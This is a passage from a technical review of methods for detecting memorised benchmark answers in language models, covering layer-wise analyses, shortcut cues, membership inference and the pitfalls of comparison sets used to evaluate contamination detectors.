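There is better evidence that memory plays some part. After training, the model completed the text of leakage items from partial prompts much more accurately, and it more often gave the right answer to the incomplete question. It did not clearly improve on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 questions fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo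 both rose. Each answer is scored directly after the question, before the model can write out any working, so lower perplexity suggests a more direct link from question to answer. On easy questions, though, the model could also work out the answer without writing out the steps.

### Where the answer appears

Yan and colleagues locate the decisive step in layers 18 to 20, which they call the Functional Anchor. They call the layers from 21 onwards Structural Adapters, and propose that these adjust the model's internal state to the retrieved answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 18 to 20 lie between 68% and 75% of the way through the network. If the proposal is right, recall in this model happens well past the middle, which is hard to reconcile with LogitTrace's account of early commitment in related Qwen models.

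The first evidence comes from activation patching. Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain returned. Patching the MLPs restored much more than patching attention. The effect was large from the early layers through layer 20, then fell sharply at layer 21. In Llama, almost none of the gain returned at any depth.

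Patches in much earlier layers worked about as well as those in layers 18 to 20, so this pattern does not single out those three layers. It shows that the original model's remaining layers can turn the transplanted signal into a right answer as long as the patch comes before layer 21. To narrow the range, Yan and colleagues also replace parts of each MLP's weights with uniform or random values and measure how much the output probabilities change. For two of the three parts, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22, which they interpret as the place where training changed the model most. But the procedure, as they describe it, doesn't compare weights before and after training, so it measures how much the output depends on a layer, whether or not training changed that layer.

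Two further analyses do point to the same region. The average updates for leakage and stable items differed most at layers 18 to 20, and a linear probe separated the two groups best at layer 20. The original model failed on every question in one group and on none in the other, so the probe may have learned to recognise harder questions.

Yan and colleagues applied the logit lens to two runs on one MATH-500 question, which asks for $a + b$ when the solution to $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$ is written as $a < x < b$. The solution is $-1 < x < 5$, so the answer is 4. In the successful run, the MLP at layer 19 gave the answer an early boost. The signal dipped at layers 21 and 22. The MLP at layer 23, 86% of the way through the network, then wrote "4" strongly into the residual stream, where it stayed until the output.

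In the other run, the model output "3". The MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still wrote "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. Yan and colleagues conclude that the later MLPs hold the memorised answer permanently, and that the strength of the earlier signal determines whether that answer reaches the output.

The model's written working, printed in the paper's appendix, suggests a simpler explanation. In the successful run, the model solved the inequality correctly and wrote that $-1 + 5 = 4$ before it stated the final answer, so it only had to copy the 4. In the failed run, it wrote a short program that halved both bounds but added 1 only to the lower one. This left −1 and 4, whose sum is 3. The final "3" was the correct result of a faulty program, so the model could have output it without any failure of memory. The "4" in the late layers could be the memorised answer, but it could equally be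 the upper bound in the program or the 4 in the question.

Two more leakage items showed a similar rise, dip and second rise, as did a successful run of Qwen3-8B. In Llama and OLMo, the answer became readable only in the last few layers, whether it was right or wrong. Yan and colleagues regard this as a sign that those models lack the retrieval mechanism. However, Curth and colleagues found that the depth at which answers become readable differs between model families for reasons unrelated to memory. There is no lens reading for a question that Qwen solved without having memorised it. If "4" also rose at layer 19 and again at layer 23 on a freshly written inequality, the pattern would simply be how Qwen produces answers. Reading the position directly after the question, before any working, would also rule out copying from the working.

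### Resetting the layers

Yan and colleagues then reset the MLP weights in either layers 18 to 20 or layers 21 and 22 of the trained model to their values before the training, and tested the model on leakage items again.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on false rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

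Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that the training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 points on MinervaMath, so these layers contribute to the gain. Yan and colleagues also infer that they matter more than layers 21 and 22, but they compare resetting three layers with resetting two. On MATH-500, the loss per layer was 4 points for layers 18 to 20 and 3 points for layers 21 and 22. On MinervaMath, it was about 5 points for both groups.

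Accuracy on stable items hardly changed, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning does not depend on these layers. But the way they chose the items could also explain why accuracy fell on leakage items and not on stable ones. Leakage items are those the model answered wrongly before training and correctly after it, so they will include many borderline questions, where any small change to the weights may flip the answer. Stable items were unaffected by training, so they will tend to be unaffected by a reset too. Resetting three other layers, such as 5 to 7, would show how much of the drop on leakage items comes from this selection.

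LiveMathBench provides a partial control. Accuracy on its wrong-to-right items stayed at 70% in every condition, although the same rule had selected them. This supports the memory explanation, but the group is probably small, since the benchmark has 100 questions and the trained model answered only 21% of them correctly in a later test. The resets also affected LiveMathBench's stable items more than its wrong-to-right items. If layers 18 to 22 only retrieved contaminated answers, resetting them should not have affected stable items on a clean benchmark.

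The reverse experiment did not support the proposed circuit. Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights in some layers and reset all the others. On MinervaMath, the model scored 42% when they kept only layers 18 to 20, 32% when they kept only 21 and 22, and 46% when they kept all five. The original model scored 50%. The changes in these five layers therefore reproduced none of the gain by themselves, so changes elsewhere in the network must matter too.

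The effect was larger in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On its 38 leakage items from MATH-500, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy from 39.5% to 2.6% (from 15 correct answers to one). But 15 out of 38 is a very low starting point for questions the trained model was supposed to get right.

### Turning single neurons up and down

In a more precise intervention, Yan and colleagues selected ten neurons per layer and multiplied their activations by a fixed factor while the model generated its answer. At layer 18, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy on leakage items by 3.8%, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4%. Neither change had a systematic effect on clean questions.

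These shifts are small. In the paper's map of results for all 28 layers, accuracy moves in steps of 2.5 points, as it would with 40 questions, and changes of more than 4 points also occur at layers outside the proposed circuit. The selection rule also favours neurons whose output promotes the tokens of the correct answer, so amplifying them could help the model reach that answer whether or not it had memorised it.

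One question asks for an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, which equals 2. The model normally gets it wrong. With the neurons amplified, it wrote out partial sums that reached 2.519 and were still rising, then gave their limit as 2. The answer evidently did not come from the working, which makes this look more like recall than the inequality does. If it was recall, it came late, since the logit lens showed "2" only in the last two layers. But the researchers had chosen the neurons partly because they promote "2", so amplifying them may have supplied the answer.

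The last test combines this intervention with a detector. A probe at layer 19 scores each question, and the program halves the activations of 50 neurons only if the score exceeds a strict threshold. The probe flagged 79 of 128 leakage items from MATH-500, and the intervention turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones. The probe flagged none of the 30 questions in AIME 2025, none of the 100 in LiveMathBench and 3 of 100 in another recent benchmark.

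The selected neurons evidently mattered for those 19 answers. The answers to the other 60 flagged questions remained correct, so either they did not depend on these neurons or the suppression was too weak. The program never intervened on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the unchanged scores there are not evidence that the intervention leaves reasoning intact. The probe could also be identifying MATH-500 questions by their style or difficulty. Running it on new problems written to resemble MATH-500 could test this.

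### Problems seen during reinforcement learning

Yan and colleagues study answers that a model had memorised before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning can also cause contamination, if the model practises on test problems. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, try to detect such problems from the model's internal vectors, without looking for an answer.

For each problem, a second model writes similar problems with different numbers. The researchers then blank out an important piece of information in all of them and measure how far the vectors move at each layer. If $S_0$ is the movement for the original problem, and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation for the similar ones, the first measure is

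$$\mathrm{RSM} = \frac{S_0 - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

A movement of 12, compared with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, gives a value of 2. The idea is that removing a detail moves the vectors further when the model has memorised the problem. Two other measures record whether the vectors move in the same direction as for the similar problems, and how much they vary when the incomplete problem is reworded. The final score is the average of all three measures over all layers.

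Gwak and colleagues tested the detector on three models, using 30 problems from each model's own training and 30 from AIME 2026. The detector scored 0.80 for LIMR, 0.63 for Eurus and 0.54 for an OLMo model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty is large because there were so few problems. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 19% of the training problems for Eurus, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 44%.

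The two sets also differed in difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from which Eurus was trained, solved 8 of the 30 training problems but only one of the AIME problems when given five attempts at each. Gwak and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, using seen and unseen problems from the same source. In that comparison, the scores were still 0.78 to 0.82 for LIMR and 0.62 to 0.72 for Eurus. This check, for which Yan and colleagues have no equivalent, makes the LIMR result considerably more convincing as evidence of exposure.

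The signal was spread across the layers. For LIMR, which also derives from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the early, middle and late thirds of the network each gave a score of about 0.8. This is consistent with a recalled answer appearing only around layer 23, because the detector averages vectors over the whole question and measures how they change when the question changes. A model may process a familiar problem differently from the first layers onwards, even if the answer appears only in later layers.

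## Easy questions and misleading cues that also produce early answers

How early a model settles on an answer depends on many things besides memorisation. Several groups have measured this while studying how models use their layers. Most were not studying contamination, but their results give a baseline for any detector that treats early answers as suspicious. The table lists average depths from Gupta and colleagues for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers. Each figure is roughly the first layer at which a tuned lens ranks the model's final output token first.

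| Token the model is about to output | Layer |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Third token of a three-token fact | 12 |
| Fact that is a single token | 15 |
| Noun, verb or adjective in ordinary text | close to 20 |
| Second token of a three-token fact | 20 |
| First token of a three-token fact | 27 |

### Defaults that turn out to be right

After Pythia's first layer, the top token is a very common one more than 75% of the time, and about a fifth of these tokens are also the final output. So for about one Wikipedia passage in seven, the final output is a very common token that was already on top after one layer. At that point the model has hardly combined any context, and it ranks the same few words first almost everywhere. Sometimes they are correct. When the top token after the first layer is not among the thousand most common, it is almost never the final output.

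This probably explains much of why determiners settle early. To check whether the tuned lens itself had learned to favour "the", Gupta and colleagues retrained it with that word's weight cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common early guess, so the preference seems to come from the model's own vectors.

Benchmark answers are rarely determiners, but some are similarly safe guesses. A competition problem is more likely to have the answer 2 than 719. If a model tends to predict small numbers at the start of any answer, small answers will appear to settle early whether or not the model has seen the problems.

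### Choosing from a list

Multiple-choice questions can also produce default answers. Gupta and colleagues gave models questions from MMLU and three other tasks with fixed options, each after four worked examples. The valid options rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, and the models chose among them in the second half. On MMLU, Pythia's top-ranked letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

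Suppose option A leads by default from layer 15, but the model only selects an answer at layer 25. A question whose answer is A has a commitment layer of 15, and a question whose answer is C has a commitment layer of 25, even though the model selected both answers at layer 25.

The researchers tested the two phases without a lens. They took the vector at the answer position while a model judged the sentiment of a film review, and copied it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer beyond the middle.

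This is good causal evidence about when the vector starts to determine the kind of answer. It is weaker evidence about when the model selects one sentiment word over the other, because the researchers counted either word as a success. Finding that layer would require counting how often the output was the specific word the model would have given for the source review.

The first layer at which the valid options fill the top ranks of the tuned lens also predicted where the switch would happen in three models, but not in Llama 3 8B. On sentiment questions, that model ranked "neutral" near the top, though it was not an option, and on MMLU a lower-case letter sometimes took one of the top places. The model had narrowed down its answer well before the valid options filled the top ranks.

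### Later tokens of the same answer

The correct continuation of "The Statue of Liberty is located in" is "New York City". In correct three-token answers like this one, the first token became Pythia's top prediction at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. All three tokens belong to correctly recalled facts, so the 15-layer difference cannot come from recalling some facts and not others. The third token comes early because the first two leave few alternatives.

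Single-token facts appeared much earlier than the first token of longer ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of a long answer before it can start. That is possible, but the two groups contain different facts, and the gap disappeared for facts that the models got wrong.

A token can settle even earlier if it has already appeared in the text. In one solution that Chen and colleagues plot layer by layer, the answer "13" settles in a late layer when the model first writes it and in earlier layers when the model repeats it. This is another reason to take the reading at the position before the model writes any working, as LogitTrace does.

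### Whether harder problems use more layers

The memorisation hypothesis also implies that a model needs more layers to work out an answer than to recall one. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and found little sign of it.

One experiment skipped a single layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time while the model processed school mathematics problems, and measured how the updates from later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, although it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. If the model solved a problem in stages, with each layer using the result of an earlier one, skipping a layer should disrupt those that follow. The late layers therefore seem to adjust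 the prediction more or less independently.

They then summarised how deep the important layers lie in a depth score:

$$d = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \frac{e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on the processing of later tokens. In a four-layer model, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, while effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3. The researchers computed the score for 20 problems at each difficulty level of the MATH benchmark, and for 20 questions at each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts together. The score stayed flat across difficulty levels and numbers of steps.

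The score could miss some computation in late layers. It measures effects on later tokens, so it leaves out computation that affects only the token being predicted. As Curth and colleagues point out, it also averages over all the tokens of an answer. Most tokens in a written solution are easy, so a few that need many layers would barely change the average.

The transformer architecture allows models to use more depth for later steps. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did this, but a Llama model they fine-tuned on the same kind of problem mostly did not.

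Curth and colleagues gave their family puzzles one-word answers so that they could read a single position instead of averaging over tokens. For example, a two-step story states that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister called Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The main stories have up to ten steps, and the researchers used 100 stories of each length.

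In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. In most smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for every length, but these models solved few of the stories. So an easier question can produce an earlier answer, at least in capable models, even when the story is newly generated.

Activation patching, however, showed that in longer stories, information about a relation started to spread from its own word to later words at earlier layers. In the main set of stories, this information also reached the final position at earlier layers on average, but not in stories with more varied relations. A model may therefore handle a longer chain partly by starting earlier, which would not delay its answer.

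The result also depended on the fine-tuning method. When the researchers trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the puzzles, the right answers to longer stories appeared in later layers, as the hypothesis would predict. When they used LoRA to train only the attention weights, the right answers appeared at similar depths for stories of every length. The LoRA models also solved stories of 11 to 15 steps after training on at most ten, and they did better on these than the models with all weights trained. The models could not have recalled the answers, since the test stories were new and the names were placeholders such as "Person1". The long stories may contain shortcuts, because the family trees cover only three generations. Even so, a model can evidently solve new problems of very different lengths without needing later layers to reach the answers to longer ones.

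A late answer need not reflect more reasoning either. For example, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy fell from up to 50% to 10% on ten-step stories, where a blank often displaced the answer. Curth and colleagues suspect that their prompt partly caused this, because the puzzles did not use the format that developers had trained the model to expect. If the right relation leads at layer 30 of 40 and the blank takes over at layer 39, the commitment layer is 39. Someone who saw only that number might infer a long computation, but the last layers only replaced the answer with a formatting token.

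The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In pretrained models, difficulty changes the layer at which the answer appears by at most a few layers in the puzzles, and it doesn't change the depth score. The shift in the puzzles is small compared with the 15-layer gap between the first and third tokens of a single fact.

### A computed sum that surfaces late

There are about 320,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and get a three-digit sum, so a model that does this reliably has probably not stored every answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) followed such sums through the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Under the logit lens, the correct token first ranked top between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29 (22.3% of cases).

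The sum was available well before that. From about layer 19, linear probes could distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, almost perfectly, and could also detect whether each column produced a carry. For a typical problem, a probe can recover the sum around ten layers before the logit lens ranks it first. The logit lens therefore gives a better estimate of when the model converts the result into an output token than of when it does the addition.

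Probes for the individual digits of the sum became reliable only after about layer 28, which Yan interprets as a separate, later stage. But the sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so the probe at layer 19 was already decoding a digit. The digit probes may have become reliable later simply because their task was harder. According to the preprint's appendix, Yan had 4,000 problems for each group of ten sums but only 1,000 for the digit probes, which also covered a much wider range of sums.

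Yan argues that the order in which these signals appear favours computation over rote memory. This is plausible for three-digit sums, but the timing is weak evidence for it without memorised sums for comparison. The wrong sums that Du and colleagues planted in a small transformer were certainly memorised, and they too became the leading answer only at the last layer.

An earlier study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), likewise treats a gradual approach to the answer as a sign of calculation. Its better evidence comes from the contents of the layers. In one example, layer 33 favoured even numbers, and layer 45 favoured numbers with a particular last digit. A model that had looked up the sum would not have to narrow it down in this way.

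### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues use late settling as a measure of effort. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in a written solution that settle in roughly the last 15% of the layers:

$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[c_t \geq \lceil 0.85\,L \rceil\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers and $c_t$ the settling depth of token $t$. In a model with 36 layers, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. Settling means that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the layer's probabilities and the final ones has fallen to 0.5 or less:

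$$D_\ell = H\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(p_L + p_\ell)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_\ell)$$

$H$ is entropy with base-2 logarithms, so the divergence ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common.

The threshold is more lenient than it seems. Suppose the final output is "7" with nearly 100% probability, while an earlier layer gives "7" 30% and "3" 70%. The divergence is 0.49, so the token counts as settled at that layer even though "3" is clearly ahead. The settling depth can therefore come well before the commitment layer for the same token.

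The researchers tested eight model variants on four sets of competition problems and science questions, with 25 solutions per question. They sorted the solutions into five groups by ratio and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between ratio and accuracy averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and test, compared with 0.605 for the best measure of confidence and −0.594 for the length of the solution. It varied widely and was negative in two of the 32 combinations. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it was 0.91 on HMMT 2025 but −0.66 on AIME 2024.

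Recall might explain that reversal, since a model that remembered some of the 2024 answers could answer both early and correctly. However, the GPQA science questions are even older, and the same model's correlation on them was 0.83.

It is also doubtful that the ratio measures how much a model works on the problem. On AIME 2025, the researchers generated 48 solutions per problem with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 94.0% when they computed the ratio from whole solutions and 94.7% when they used only the first 50 tokens, by which point a model has barely restated the problem. The ratio may partly reflect how a solution is written, because connecting words settle early and wordy solutions contain more of them. Raising the reasoning level of the GPT-OSS models, which makes them write longer solutions, lowered the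 ratio and improved accuracy.

A high ratio may well help identify good solutions, but that does not show that an answer that settles early took no reasoning, let alone that the model remembered it.

### Cues that take effect at the first layer

A misleading cue can produce a very early answer. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed this in image classifiers using prediction depth, a measure that Baldock and colleagues had introduced. They added a small white patch to each image in a standard ten-class set of handwritten Japanese characters, with the patch's position depending on the class. They trained one network on the altered images and another on the originals.

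The average prediction depth was 1.06 with the patches and 5.25 without them. The images were otherwise the same, so the patches caused the drop in depth. On original images, the network trained with patches scored about 8%, no better than guessing, while the other scored about 98%. The first network had learned where the patches were and almost nothing about the characters. The drop can be explained without memorisation of particular images, because a patch reveals the class of a new image just as well.

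A second experiment showed which cues a network will use. The lower half of each image was a coat or a dress, and the upper half always matched it in the training data. When the upper half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to classify than clothing, blanking out that half cut accuracy from 99.95% to 50.75%, because the network had ignored the clothes. When the upper half was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify, accuracy was still 98.95% with that half blanked out. Networks thus come to depend mostly on easy cues, and easy cues tend to produce early answers.

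The researchers also studied a naturally occurring cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain in an X-ray instead of the condition. A 121-layer network separated patients from healthy people with a score of 0.94 when the patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not (0.5 is chance). The average prediction depth was 53 for the set with drains and 75 for the set without. This is weaker evidence than the patch experiment, because the two sets contain different patients, and a collapsed lung that needs a drain may also be easier to see.

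Murali and colleagues recommend treating early predictions as suspicious mainly when the task is difficult. Ordinary handwritten digits had an average depth of only 2.2, even without a misleading cue. The same caution applies to contamination. An early answer needs an explanation if the problem defeats most experts, but not if it is a simple sum.

### Cues that take effect at the last layers

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a cue through the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They trained the model to label extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the "negative" actor's name, and its accuracy on negative reviews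 fell from 70% to 33% when they contained the "positive" actor's name.

The researchers used path patching to find out how the names misled the model. Path patching is a form of activation patching that also controls which later parts of the network receive the replaced activations. The first MLP, and to a lesser extent later ones, added information at the position of the name. A few attention heads in the last two layers then carried it to the answer position, where it favoured one label. Activating this route alone, in a review with a neutral name, reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. Switching off the heads cut the average harm of misleading names from 30 points to 6.

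Eshuijs and colleagues call these decisions premature because the name pushes the model towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. The decision still happens late in the model's layers. The researchers did not plot a layer trajectory, but the important heads are in the last two layers, so a logit lens at the answer position would probably show little effect of the name before those layers.

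The white patch may act so much earlier because the two methods take their readings in different places. Prediction depth compares whole images, so a patch anywhere in the image can affect the result at the first layer. A logit lens reads one position in the text, so a cue elsewhere can't affect the reading until attention moves it there. A detector that reads only the answer position could therefore miss a cue that the model had processed at its first layer.

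### Early answers without memory

A model may settle on "2" by the middle of the network even when the problem was certainly not in its training data. It may be biased towards starting answers with "2", or it may have copied the number from the question or responded to wording that usually goes with small answers. Each of these shortcuts would produce "2" just as early on many questions where "2" is wrong, so early wrong answers are worth counting. If they are common on problems written after the model was trained, then its early answers mostly come from such shortcuts, and early right answers on an older benchmark are weak evidence of memorisation.

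The question may also just be easy for the model. This is harder to rule out, because easy and memorised questions both produce early, correct answers. As with the MMLU questions that LogitTrace flagged, the best check is how well comparable models do on the question if they never trained on it.

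## Testing whether a detector sees memory or differences between datasets

Researchers usually test a contamination detector on two sets of items, one from the model's training data and one that it was not trained on. If the sets also differ in other ways, the detector can tell them apart without detecting memorisation. Suppose the training items are news reports from 2016 and the others are from 2023. A program that looks for words such as "pandemic" and "ChatGPT" will separate them almost perfectly, and would do just as well if the model had been trained on neither set. A classifier that reads a model's internal vectors can use the same shortcut, since the vectors contain information about the text's topic, period and style. A difference in difficulty can also mislead a detector, because the answers to easy questions can settle in early layers too.

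### Telling the sets apart without the model

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate seen texts from unseen ones in eight published test sets without querying any model. One test set, WikiMIA, takes its seen texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. A simple program extracted the dates in each text and labelled the text as seen if the latest date fell before 2023. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this program found 52.3% of the seen texts and a classifier that counted words found 94.7%, while the best published method that used a model found 43.2%.

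A smaller gap in dates did not remove the problem. Another test set compares research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference deadline. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a search for telltale words found 2.7% of the seen papers and the best published method found 2.5%. The difference is negligible, as it is on two more of the eight sets. The word search doesn't use the model, so a method that only matches it provides no evidence about the model. The published methods may still have detected some memory, but these test sets can't show it.

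*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used better-matched data. The Pythia models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, but not on its test portion. Duan and colleagues tried five methods on both portions and measured the AUC, the chance that a random seen text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. No method reached 60% on any kind of text except computer code, where the AUCs were higher.

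They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles from August 2023 or later. The best method's AUC on the largest model rose from 57.9% to 79.6%, although neither the model nor the method had changed. Das and colleagues later reached 79.9% on this test set without using the model.

Duan and colleagues attribute the rise to the unseen texts overlapping less with the training data. In the original unseen Wikipedia texts, more than 30% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the Pile, but in the newer articles only 13.9% did. They produced a similar effect without any gap in dates by keeping only unseen medical papers with an overlap of at most 20%, which raised one method's AUC from 51.2% to 79.2%. Choosing unseen texts that overlap little with the training data can therefore make a poor detector look good.

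Despite these near-chance results, training can leave a detectable trace. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that needs much more compute because it trains many additional models for comparison. It detected membership in models with up to a billion parameters, though the AUC stayed below 70% in practical settings. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when it tests many documents together.

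If seen items score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than unseen ones on average, the AUC is only 53%, which is useless for judging a single problem. But with 1,000 items in each set, the difference between the averages is more than twice its standard error, so it would usually be detectable. Averaging also makes differences in style or difficulty easier to detect, so the choice of comparison set matters even more.

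### A probe that worked on one kind of split

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, looked in a model's hidden states for signs that a text was in its training data. They collected texts that the model had not seen, fine-tuned the model on a random half of them, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two halves. The classifier's input was the hidden-state vector at the end of a prompt that presented the text and asked whether it was correct. They then applied the classifier to the original model's hidden states to judge whether other texts had been in its training data.

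The probe's AUC on WikiMIA with Pythia-2.8B was 69.8%, against 65.5% for the best older method. A second test used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark items, with seen and unseen items drawn from the same benchmark. The AUC was 54.0% for PubMedQA, a set of medical questions that the model had seen once, and 51.9% for CommonsenseQA, which it had seen twice. With about 800 items of each kind in the test, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the 54.0% may reflect a weak but real signal, while the 51.9% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

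Dates are a likely reason for the better result on WikiMIA, but there are other possible reasons. The two tests used different models, and Wikipedia text is widely copied, so Pythia may have seen those passages many times. The probe also cannot have learned to recognise dates directly, because Liu and colleagues assigned its training texts to the two halves at random. However, they chose the layer and the learning rate by performance on part of WikiMIA, which favours settings that separate old text from new. The probe may also respond to text that resembles the training data in general, as older Wikipedia articles do. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe found 16.7% of the seen texts, about a third as many as the date program, so its success on WikiMIA does not require memory of particular pages.

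### Exchangeable sets

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) starts from the probe of Liu and colleagues and says that a fair test would need exchangeable sets of seen and unseen items, meaning that nobody could use their text to tell the sets apart better than by chance. Braun describes three ways to build such sets.

The only exact test is random assignment, in which researchers divide one pool of items at random, train the model on one half and withhold the other. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports such a test on 1,400 texts from one corpus, with a model's training continued on half of them. Random assignment requires control over the training, so it can't be used on a finished commercial model.

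Researchers can also commission a new benchmark to match an existing one. GSM1k, for example, contains 1,000 new school mathematics problems written to match the older GSM8K in human success rate, number of steps and size of answers. The match is good only if the writers thought of every property that matters. The remaining option is to use the held-out portion of the training corpus, as Duan and colleagues did with the Pile. This match is also approximate, since some parts of a corpus may change over time. Most benchmarks have no exchangeable counterpart, and Braun accepts that the method can't be applied to them.

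A benchmark's own training and test portions may not be exchangeable, even though they seem a convenient pair for testing a detector. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran three detection methods in 335 evaluations where they knew or could establish what the model had trained on. The methods gave the correct outcome in 199 (59%).

One of the methods, LLM Dataset Inference, tests whether a suspect set as a whole looks more familiar to the model than a comparison set. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to OLMo 2, an open model that had trained on the training portion of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method flagged the training portions of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. It was right about GSM8K, but perhaps only because it responds to differences between training and test portions. A detector that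 always answered "not trained" would have been right in 15 of these 18 evaluations, three more than this method.

Another method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses a small language model to write comparison texts. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained this generator on 2,000 documents per source, a classifier that saw only the text separated real from generated passages with an AUC of 79% to 90%, and the detector was right in 12 of 32 cases. With a generator trained on nearly all the available data, the text classifier's AUC fell to between 51% and 57%, and the detector was right in 23 of 32 cases. The detector had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the better comparison texts.

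The remaining method, CoDeC, measures how often a model becomes less confident about an item after reading another item from the same dataset. It gave similar scores to the seen and unseen parts of a dataset. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot yet replace openness about training data.

### A baseline for every layer

Braun's own method trains a linear probe at each layer to separate a suspect set, which the model may have seen, from a reference set, which it has not. Plotting the probes' accuracy against depth gives a depth profile. This is different from a layer trajectory, which follows the model's answer to one question.

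The probe must read the vector before the answer appears in the text. A vector from after the answer reflects how well the answer matched the model's predictions, so the probe could separate the sets by how well the model does on them. If contamination has raised the model's accuracy on the suspect set, such a probe will succeed, but only by detecting the higher accuracy, so its success can't help explain why the accuracy is higher.

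One way to allow for differences in text is to train a second classifier on features unrelated to memory, such as word length, and subtract its accuracy from the probe's. Adding more of these control features can make the test worse. Braun tested this on simulated data with no contamination, where a sound test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate was 0.03 with 96 control features and 0.99 with 1,200. With 1,200, the control classifier had more features to fit but no more items to learn from, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, and the probe appeared to detect something beyond the differences in text.

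Braun therefore compares layers with each other, using weights that are negative for early layers, positive for late ones, and sum to zero. Subtracting the same amount from every layer, such as the control classifier's accuracy, then doesn't change the result. But the profile may slope across layers for reasons unrelated to memory, since a difference in style can become easier or harder to detect with depth. In some simulations without contamination, this slope alone produced false alarms 72% of the time.

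The remedy is a placebo baseline. Braun splits part of the reference set into two groups that differ on some surface feature, choosing the split so that the groups are about as easy to tell apart at the embedding layer, before any processing, as the suspect and reference sets are. The model has seen neither group, so a probe trained to separate them shows what an ordinary difference in text looks like at each depth. The final statistic is

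$$T = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(a_\ell - b_\ell\right), \qquad \sum_{\ell} w_\ell = 0$$

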